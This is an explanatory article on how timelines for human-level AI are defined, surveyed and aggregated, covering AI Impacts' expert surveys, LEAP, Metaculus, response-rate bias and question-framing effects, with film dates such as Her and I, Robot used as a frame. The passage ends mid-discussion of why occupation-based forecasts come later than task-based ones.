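# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, and judging whether the dates in films are plausible

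## What is being dated: human-level AI in forecasts and in films

Human-level AI loosely means a machine that can do most or all of what people can do. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. Some timelines come from surveys of AI researchers, some from panels and websites that collect estimates from experienced forecasters, and some from models that extend measured trends. Films also give dates, though usually to serve the story. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) puts a talking computer, HAL 9000, in charge of a spacecraft in 2001, and *I, Robot* (2004) shows a Chicago full of household robots in 2035. Comparing a film's date with a forecaster's requires first establishing what each date refers to.

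Viewers usually place the story of Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) in 2025. Theodore, who writes other people's letters for a living, buys an operating system that takes the name Samantha, sorts his mail, talks with him through the day and becomes his lover. Most people would call that human-level AI. They would probably also use that term for the event that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers to date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports the group's October 2023 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

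Samantha does not meet that definition, because "every task" includes physical ones. The survey's list of milestones includes folding laundry and wiring a house, which a voice in an earpiece cannot do. HLMI could also arrive without anything like Samantha. Respondents had to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the machines need not be on sale, whereas Theodore buys his. A single machine need not do everything, since a robot surgeon and a theorem-prover could share the work. The definition also excludes tasks that depend on being human, such as jury service, and being someone's lover arguably belongs among them. Theodore still has a job, but that does not show whether his society has HLMI, because a society could have it and go on paying people to work.

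### Five definitions

Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is close to the definition of HLMI, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet respondents put FAOL decades later. Both definitions require that machines cost less than people, but neither requires that anyone deploy them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as needing economic deployment, but the survey rules this out by telling respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

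Another much-cited definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record). It uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is common but has no agreed meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI may not cost more than the workers it replaces.

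A footnote to the same post defines the event differently, as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so someone who read only the footnote would have a different event in mind. Strictly, the panelists are forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

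Metaculus, a website where registered users forecast and earn points for accuracy, takes a more mechanical approach and lists tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI began life in 2020 under a grander title, and the original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four of them, for a single unified system. The system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation;
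- score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The site's question on the "first general" AI sets much harder criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, preserves an earlier wording. In that version, the conversation test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and uses judges who are trying to expose the system as a machine. The system must answer questions across many academic subjects with 90% average accuracy and no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming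 problems at the first attempt. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari when given suitable robotic arms and written instructions.

At the end of October 2025, the site's forecasters estimated that AI would pass the easier set of tests in October 2027 (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*) and the harder set in June 2033. Both estimates have since changed, but these two came from the same website on the same day, so the difference in tests probably accounts for most of the gap of more than five years.

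| Term | Needs a body? | Cost limit | Reliability | Deployment | Film machines that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | In effect yes, since physical tasks count | Cheaper than human workers | Better than workers; no failure rate given | None | None clearly. The robots of *I, Robot* do housework, but people still run the police and the laboratories |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | In effect yes, since manual occupations count | Cheaper than human workers | As for HLMI | None | None clearly, for the same reason |
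| AGI in LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | Up to five times human labour | Better than the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks; no failure rate given | On sale, though not necessarily in wide use | Samantha, probably. HAL perhaps on ability; the film gives no price |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | None | "Reliably" passes the conversation test | None; a demonstration or a credible statement by the developer is enough | HAL and Samantha, on any fair guess |
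| First general AI (Manifold) | Robotic skill, once someone supplies the arms | None | One good demonstration is enough for the conversation and the model car | None beyond a public announcement | Sonny, the central robot of *I, Robot*. Samantha only if she could also work a pair of arms |

The last column is partly guesswork, because a film shows a machine in only a few scenes. *2001*, for example, never shows HAL taking an exam.

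Even researchers use the same label for different things. Sarma and colleagues trace "high-level machine intelligence" to an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, where it meant carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts uses the same term to mean doing every task better and for less money than human workers. The RAND review also distinguishes three things a date might refer to: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its use in widespread products; and a measurable effect on the economy or on security. Electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began adopting it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag can't be applied unchanged to AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects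 no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### What a forecast consists of

A careful forecast of human-level AI is a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each year. If T is the year of arrival, the curve is the cumulative distribution F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which never falls as t increases. The 10% year is the year the curve reaches 0.1. The 50% year, or median year, is the year it reaches 0.5, which means the forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

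Newspapers tend to print only the median, which leaves out most of the forecast. In August 2025, the curve on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041. The second quarter of the probability covers less than five years and the third more than nine. A forecaster with this curve thinks 2028 quite possible and would not be astonished if the system had still not arrived in 2045. The curve also left 1.4% for dates after 2199. Long tails like this make the average much later than the median, so it matters which of the two a website displays. Manifold's page gives an "expected" year, about 2036, for its copy of the question.

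Some curves never get to 100%, because the event may not happen at all. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Only on the condition that this happens did the experts give their quartiles: 2039, 2050 and 2065. Reports of "AGI by 2050" drop the condition. Multiplying through gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is approximate. The medians of two separate answers need not belong to the same person.)

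"AGI by 2040" means little unless AGI is defined. On these curves, the chance by that year is a little over 10% if AGI means FAOL in the 2023 survey, about 20% on LEAP's definition, and around 70% on the August 2025 curve for Metaculus's general AI. One person could accept all three numbers without contradiction, because each is for a different definition.

A starker case is the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, which came out on 8 October 2026 with nine predictions for the following twelve months. Most name something an outsider could look for, such as a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase. But one entry in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition or probability. The report's writers grade their own predictions in the next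 year's edition as hit, partial or miss, and explain each grade. That openness is useful, but to grade this prediction they will have to choose a meaning for AGI after the fact. The prediction is bold but ordinary if AGI means passing Metaculus's weaker tests, while almost no surveyed researcher would give it much probability if AGI means that machines can do every job on Earth.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

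AI systems on sale in late 2026 are strongest at work done on a screen. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that tests in mathematics, science and coding that were meant to last for years are nearing their ceilings within months, and that AI has solved four open mathematical problems in one collection by itself and five more with people. By Anthropic's own index, its Claude models led 26% of its measured model research in August 2026, while researchers set the tasks and supervised. In a May measurement cited by the Forecasting Research Institute, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. Ability remains uneven and sometimes drops from one model to the next. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists running a business among the things AI still struggles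 with, and no one has shown a system improving itself for long without human direction. Robots are further behind. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found in February that delivery robots and warehouse pickers were in commercial use, but that most other handling and assembly was still in the laboratory, typically at a third to a tenth of human speed. Later results look better. By the company Skild's own measure, its model scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks after watching video demonstrations, against 9% for a comparison system. Benaich, who reports this result, invests in robotics firms.

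So it matters whether a definition includes physical work. Definitions that leave it out require more of what AI already does well, though LEAP's standard, which covers every non-physical occupation, is still far higher than a good test score. For the other definitions, robotics may well be the last requirement met. Furniture has larger parts than a model Ferrari, yet Rivière and Denain placed furniture assembly at the "early research stage", since robots had demonstrated only fragments of the task and a person still had to drive the screws.

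### What "plausible" means

A date is plausible if a defensible forecast gives it a non-negligible probability, even if no one expects that date. HLMI by 2027 was plausible to researchers in 2023, who as a group gave it a 10% chance, although their median date was 2047.

In that definition, a "defensible" forecast states what it is forecasting, shows how it got its numbers, and does not rest on outdated evidence. "AGI 2027" as printed is not defensible, whatever happens in 2027, because it doesn't state what would count as AGI. "Non-negligible" has no natural cut-off. The AI Impacts surveys ask for the year by which respondents see a 10% chance of the event, so 10% is a convenient mark for a date that clearly passes, while a date with a 1% or 2% chance is debatable. The standard is deliberately low, so two films that put the same machine thirty years apart can both meet it.

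A film in which such a machine is at work in 2035 needs the machine to have arrived by 2035, so the number to look up is the height of the curve at that date. The chance that it arrives in exactly that year is small on nearly any forecast, and using it would make every film look implausible. For a film without such machines, the relevant number is 100% minus the height of the curve. For a story set in 2200 in which people have never managed to build a general AI, that number is about 1.4% on the Metaculus curve of August 2025.

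## Choosing whom to ask: the expert surveys and what they found

A curve's height at a given year depends on whose forecasts it shows. Many of the published dates for human-level AI come from one-off surveys, in which an organisation asks many researchers for one set of answers each and combines them. The main series is AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The HLMI dates quoted earlier come from the 2023 round. To get them, AI Impacts had to decide who counts as an expert, find those people and persuade them to answer, and any of those steps could have shifted the dates.

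### From a list of names to a set of answers

No register of AI experts exists, so AI Impacts uses authorship as a proxy for expertise. In 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at one of six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds of the survey, defends this method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She argues that anyone can inspect a list of authors, whereas readers have to trust the organisers' judgement if they pick experts by hand, and nobody knows who received a survey that spreads by word of mouth.

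Authorship is a loose test of expertise, though, because a researcher who published on image compression qualifies as readily as one who published on general reasoning. According to Grace and colleagues, half of the 2023 respondents had spent five years or less in their main area of AI. The test also excludes people who build AI systems without publishing.

The six venues yielded about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, mostly by searching papers, but 1,607 of those addresses didn't work. That left 18,459 people, or 85% of the original list, who could have received the survey.

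The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also asks about human extinction, and mentioning this in the invitation might have attracted worried researchers and put off the others. Most recipients got an announcement, an invitation and four reminders within two weeks. In 2022 the first invitations brought replies from 8–9% of recipients, and repeated reminders raised that to about 17%. Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, in case the name of a safety organisation attracted a particular kind of respondent. She saw no systematic difference, but she says this was not a careful experiment.

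To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team offered $50, or the same sum to charity, to a random 5% of the 2023 list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first asked to answer for free. Payment is meant to bring in researchers with no special interest in the topic, who would otherwise be the most likely to ignore the email.

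The team then cleaned the data. In 2023, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance of some event within ten years than within twenty. That is impossible, so the team removed those answers. When someone wrote "2033" in a box that asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It recorded "never" as 100 million years, which kept the firmest sceptics in the sample.

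Filtering removed far more people in the 2024 round. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that AI Impacts then removed 23% of them because it had invited them by mistake, leaving 1,580. This is awkward because the FAQ criticises a larger survey by University College London for apparently excluding 20% of its completed questionnaires. Removing people who never belonged to the population is easier to defend than removing people for their answers, but having to remove so many suggests that the 2024 address list was poor.

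### What a low response rate does to a date

The last step is to find out whether the people who replied differ from those who did not. Suppose a share *r* of those invited reply. Their average date is *A*, and the average among the silent would have been *B*. The average for everyone invited is then *rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*, so the published figure is off by

*A* − [*rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*] = (1 − *r*)(*A* − *B*).

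If the forecasts of people who reply and people who don't differ by ten years on average, the error is 8.5 years at a response rate of 15% and 3.5 years at 65%. If the two groups don't differ, the error is zero at any response rate. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for a median year. Writing to four times as many people reduces random error but does not change this error, because the formula doesn't include the number of replies.

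Since *B* is unknown, AI Impacts looked for indirect evidence by comparing respondents with a large number of non-respondents on details such as gender and where they had studied. Most groups had responded at similar rates, according to the journal version by Grace and colleagues. Women had replied at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who took their first degree in Asia had replied at 84% of the overall rate, and this difference bears on the dates because those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

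The effect on the result is probably small. Suppose 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia. They would then make up about 34% of the replies, and correcting for the missing six percentage points would make the average date roughly eight months earlier. This bias therefore makes the published date slightly too late, whereas critics of the survey usually worry that it is too early.

Few people dropped out of the 2023 survey halfway or skipped questions they disliked. AI Impacts found that 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, and that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Many questions still have far fewer than 2,778 answers because the software showed most questions to a random subset of participants. The HLMI date is based on answers from 1,714 people.

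### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups and published the results for each. The groups were people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants at two Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They defined the term more loosely, as AI that could do most professions at the level of a typical person. The years below are medians.

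| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI meetings in Oxford | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for AI | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Hundred most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four together | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

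The combined 50% year is 2040, even though three of the four groups gave 2048 or later, because the Oxford participants made up 42% of the sample. They were only 20% of the people invited, but they had the highest response rate. They had also chosen to spend several days at meetings about general AI, so they are the group least likely to represent the field. Averaging the four medians equally gives 2047. For the opinion of leading researchers, the last group on its own is probably the best source, though it has only 29 people.

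### The four ESPAI rounds

| Fieldwork | Venues | Invitations | Replies | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half of authors) | About 4,300 | 738 | About 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | Six | 20,066, of which 18,459 arrived | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Six | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 used | 10% | 2042 |

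*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round. The number of invitations for 2022 is calculated from the number of replies and the approximate response rate. That round has two dates because AI Impacts first published 2059, then got 2060 after cleaning the data better and changing some code. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announced the 2024 results, calls that round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but by the group's own count the 2023 round was larger.

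In 2016, researchers as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. The 50% date had barely changed six years later, but it moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the next fourteen months it moved another five years earlier, which left it 18 years away. The 10% date changed much less, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey, so the large shift in the 50% date made little difference for anyone judging a near date against the 10% mark.

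The 13-year drop most likely happened because researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023, which might have changed the results by bringing in different people, but the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the full sample. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same across the first three rounds, so the wording can't explain the drop either.

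Müller and Bostrom asked a different question from ESPAI, although their combined date of 2040 is now close to the ESPAI date of 2042. Machines should meet Müller and Bostrom's looser standard before the one for HLMI. That alone could explain why the most-cited authors said 2050 in 2013 while the first ESPAI respondents said 2061 in 2016. Even within ESPAI, asking about occupations instead of tasks gave 2098 in the 2024 round, 56 years later than the HLMI date.

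### Are the people who answered unusual?

Critics often point out that 85% or 90% of the researchers invited never answered. Grace and colleagues reply that this is normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, reports that the University College London survey got 4%.

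A sample with a normal response rate can still be biased, since the other surveys may have the same fault. But for a view held by 20% of all researchers to appear in 40% of the replies, the people who hold it would have to respond at about 2.7 times the rate of everyone else. The differences in response rate that AI Impacts measured between demographic groups are much smaller. Opinions might affect who replies more than demographics do, but the invitation contained little for people to react to.

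AI Impacts checked one way that researchers' opinions could have skewed the results. Researchers who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, and some wrote in to make sure their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about it gave the same median probability of human extinction as the whole sample, 5%. This is fairly good evidence that alarmed researchers did not inflate the extinction figures, but weaker evidence that the dates are unbiased. A researcher who expects HLMI in five years may not have thought much about its effects on society, but might still be especially glad to receive a survey on the future of AI progress.

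Some people also refuse to take part on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Of tens of thousands, twelve used it, and two of those named consequences they expected from this kind of research, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Researchers who refuse for that reason would probably have given later dates, but twelve replies are too few to show how many such researchers there are.

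The fall in the response rate, from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, is a smaller problem than it might seem, because it raises the multiplier in the formula above only from 0.85 to 0.90. Part of the fall may also come from how the rates were calculated. The 15% leaves out addresses that did not work. If the 19,874 invitations of 2024 include such addresses, the comparable figure for 2023 is just under 14%.

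### The missing laboratory staff

Employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. Portfolio gives the survey team's explanation that these companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. This method therefore makes it increasingly hard to find the people who see new models months before anyone else.

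Adding laboratory staff to the sample would change little. Suppose they should make up 5% of it and all of them are certain that HLMI will exist by 2042. Including them would raise the combined probability for that year from 50% to 52.5% and bring the 50% date forward by perhaps a year or two. The objection matters only if laboratory staff know so much more that their answers should count for more than other people's, and a survey that weights all answers equally can't reflect that.

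Relying only on staff of AI laboratories could bias the answer, because of who agrees to speak and who employs them. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a series of video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Palisade acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. A better approach is to recruit such people deliberately and report who they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how LEAP does this with technical staff of frontier companies.

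### Building AI and forecasting it

A researcher who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know when machines will be able to do every job. That also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and robotics, which machine-learning researchers rarely have to estimate for their papers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents aren't known to have unusual forecasting skill, and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly.

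The survey answers give reasons to doubt the forecasts. Individual dates for HLMI vary so widely that most must be far off, and small changes in how a question is asked shift the combined date by many years. Respondents also seem not to realise how much they disagree. When the team asked 671 of them how much their view of the HLMI date differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

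The average of many poor guesses can still be good if their errors cancel out. They may not cancel here, because researchers read the same papers and react to the same product launches. The 13-year shift in 2023 looks like many people changing their minds together.

AI Impacts defends the exercise on narrower grounds. Governments and companies act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down, and a large sample of informed guesses is often better than the guesses of the few people making a decision. Surveys can also refute claims about what experts believe, and they have refuted the claim that AI researchers as a group dismiss the possibility of HLMI within their lifetimes. This defence is sound, but it supports the 2042 date mainly as a measurement of opinion. Judging whether the date is also a good forecast requires evidence from outside the survey.

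### Old answers

AI Impacts published the 2023 results about three months after the fieldwork. It says in its FAQ that one reason for not waiting for peer review is that such results are more interesting sooner than later. The answers to the next round date from December 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts promised them "soon" in its FAQ, but they came out only in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

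Portfolio says that the age of the data does not reduce its significance. That may be fair for the questions about risk, since the extinction medians have stayed between 5% and 10% since 2016. The HLMI date is much less stable. It moved five years earlier over the last interval of fourteen months, and if it had kept moving at that pace, a survey in October 2026 would have given about 2034. This illustrates how far the date could have moved since the last survey, but it is not an estimate, because the pace may have slowed or reversed. Anyone who quotes 2042 should add that it is the view of researchers at the end of 2024.

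The University College London survey had the same problem on a smaller scale. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the survey's 4,260 respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The results were published the following spring, and by then the respondents had good reason to reconsider.

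### A quick poll of 103 researchers

The online publication Cybernews polled researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, and the results came out within the month. The poll's one clear advantage is that it is recent. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll by Playtech, states that 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists, which is the figure most likely to be repeated. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

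Together, those answers show that 66% of the sample thought AGI was no more than five years away, which looks like a far earlier forecast than ESPAI's. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. This definition excludes physical work, sets no limit on cost, and requires far less than the ability to do every task. People could reasonably disagree about whether current models already meet it. These models can write software, draft contracts and solve mathematics problems, but some people might read "a wide range" as "nearly everything a graduate can do".

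The 66% also measures something different from a point on an ESPAI curve. It is the share of respondents whose best guess falls within five years. Each respondent picked one period and gave no probabilities, so the figure doesn't show how sure any of them were.

The sample is weaker still. Playtech describes the participants as researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, including preprints. This is a condition for taking part, whereas ESPAI starts from a list of names that someone else could reconstruct. Without such a list, nobody can calculate a response rate or compare the people who answered with those who didn't. The 22.3% corresponds to 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn the sample at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, and a self-selected sample could be off by much more.

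The poll does show that some publishing researchers believed in October 2026 that AGI had arrived, so it would be false to claim that no serious researcher thinks so. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, and most of those people presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same poll, attributes the split between "it exists" and "it needs a breakthrough" to continuing disagreement about what AGI means. That seems right, and it is a reason not to compare the 22% with ESPAI's 2042 and conclude that researchers have brought their dates forward by sixteen years.

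## Wording the question and combining the answers

Unlike the Cybernews poll, ESPAI asks each respondent for three points on a curve. The survey team then has to combine more than a thousand of these sets of points into one headline year. There are several defensible ways to do this, and they give different years, but the wording of the question affects the result even more.

### From three points to a headline year

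The survey asks about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Each respondent gets one format at random and keeps it for the whole survey to avoid confusion, as AI Impacts explains in its FAQ.

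Half of the sample has therefore given years and the other half probabilities, so nobody can average the raw answers. The team first turns each person's three points into a complete curve. It uses the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ uᵏ⁻¹ e^(−u/θ) du.

Here *t* is the number of years since the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, software looks for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three stated points, which means minimising

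[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²,

where each *p* is a probability and each *t* the year that goes with it. The team then averages everyone's curves year by year. The headline year is the one in which the average reaches 50%.

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He found that the earlier analyses never justified their choice of a gamma curve, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular type of curve. The gamma is at least convenient. Only two numbers define it, and it starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it puts no probability on the past. It has no latest possible date and a long tail on the right, as people's answers tend to have.

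Fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's answers also has two drawbacks. The curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive. And because it has only two adjustable numbers, it usually can't pass through three points, so it often differs from what the respondent wrote.

### Three invented respondents

Suppose only three people answer. Ruth sees a 10% chance of HLMI within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Omar gives 8, 20 and 40 years for the same probabilities. Ines gets the fixed-years format and answers 1% within 10 years, 6% within 20 and 26% within 40.

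These numbers are chosen so that a gamma curve with *k* = 3 fits each person closely, with *θ* at 3.74 for Ruth, 7.48 for Omar and 22.4 for Ines. For *k* = 3 the integral simplifies to

F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2), with x = t/θ,

which a pocket calculator can handle. Ines never named a 50% year, but her curve reaches 50% after 60 years. The table gives the height of each curve, rounded to whole percentages.

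| Years after the survey | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Omar | 15% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Ines | 1% | 6% | 26% | 69% |
| Average of the three | 22% | 49% | 72% | 90% |
| Average with a much later third person | 22% | 47% | 63% | 67% |

The average curve reaches 50% after 20.7 years, which would be the headline figure. The three people's own curves reach 50% after 10, 20 and 60 years. The median of these is Omar's 20, close to the average curve's result, while the mean is 30.

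The last row replaces Ines with someone whose curve has the same shape but reaches 50% only after 600 years. The median of the medians stays at 20 years. The 50% point of the average curve moves from 20.7 to 22.1 years, and the average of the three 50% years rises from 30 to 210.

One respondent who expects HLMI very late cannot lower the middle of an averaged curve much, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Ines gave HLMI only a 6% chance within 20 years, so even replacing her 6% with zero lowers the average by only two percentage points. Such a respondent can delay the top of the curve much more. The average reaches 90% after 81 years with Ines in the sample, but after about 810 years with her replacement, because it cannot reach 90% until the replacement's own probability reaches 70%.

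Something similar happens in the real data. When Adamczewski reran the old method on the 2023 answers about FAOL, the average curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published year is 2116) and 80% in 2843. Averaging the years themselves would not have worked, because among people who were given fixed probabilities, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Three answers of "never", each entered as 100 million years, would be enough to produce that mean among roughly 390 people.

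### Asking for years or for probabilities

In 2023, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the half given fixed years forecast it within 34. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, so the two results should have been about the same if people had a settled probability curve in mind. Using only one format would have made the headline date 2040 or 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from giving both formats equal weight. Grace and colleagues write in their preprint that they don't know which format is more accurate, so 2047 is a compromise between two conflicting results.

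This difference already appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so curve fitting did not cause it. People who named years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at a median of 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The average answers in the second group were 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the 34 years that the gamma curves give.

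The effect also shows up in questions about single jobs. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Sarma and colleagues say that framing can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For HLMI in 2023, the difference was 17 years. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and that format produces earlier dates in ESPAI, so their estimate of 2040 may be earlier than a survey that mixed question formats would have produced.

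Comparisons between ESPAI rounds are more reliable than any single date, because every round has used both formats. Grace and colleagues note that even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. They also tested the change among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and found it far too large to explain by chance. But the survey cannot show whether researchers' expectations moved to 2040 or to 2057.

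### Asking about tasks or occupations

In the 2023 round, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, it was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Earlier rounds had put FAOL at 2136 (in 2016) and 2164 (in 2022). The gap between the two dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

The order of the dates is odder than the gap between them. Occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, yet the survey's dates put it later. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so their dates should still have been consistent with each other.

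The gap is much wider at higher probabilities. In 2023 the 10% years were 2027 and 2037, ten years apart. The gap was 20 years at 20%, 69 years at 50%, and more than 700 years at 80% (2110 and 2843). The problem therefore matters much less to someone checking whether the probability reaches 10% by a near date than to someone quoting the median.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that it was still unexplained in the 2024 round. Several explanations are possible, and the survey contains some evidence on most of them.

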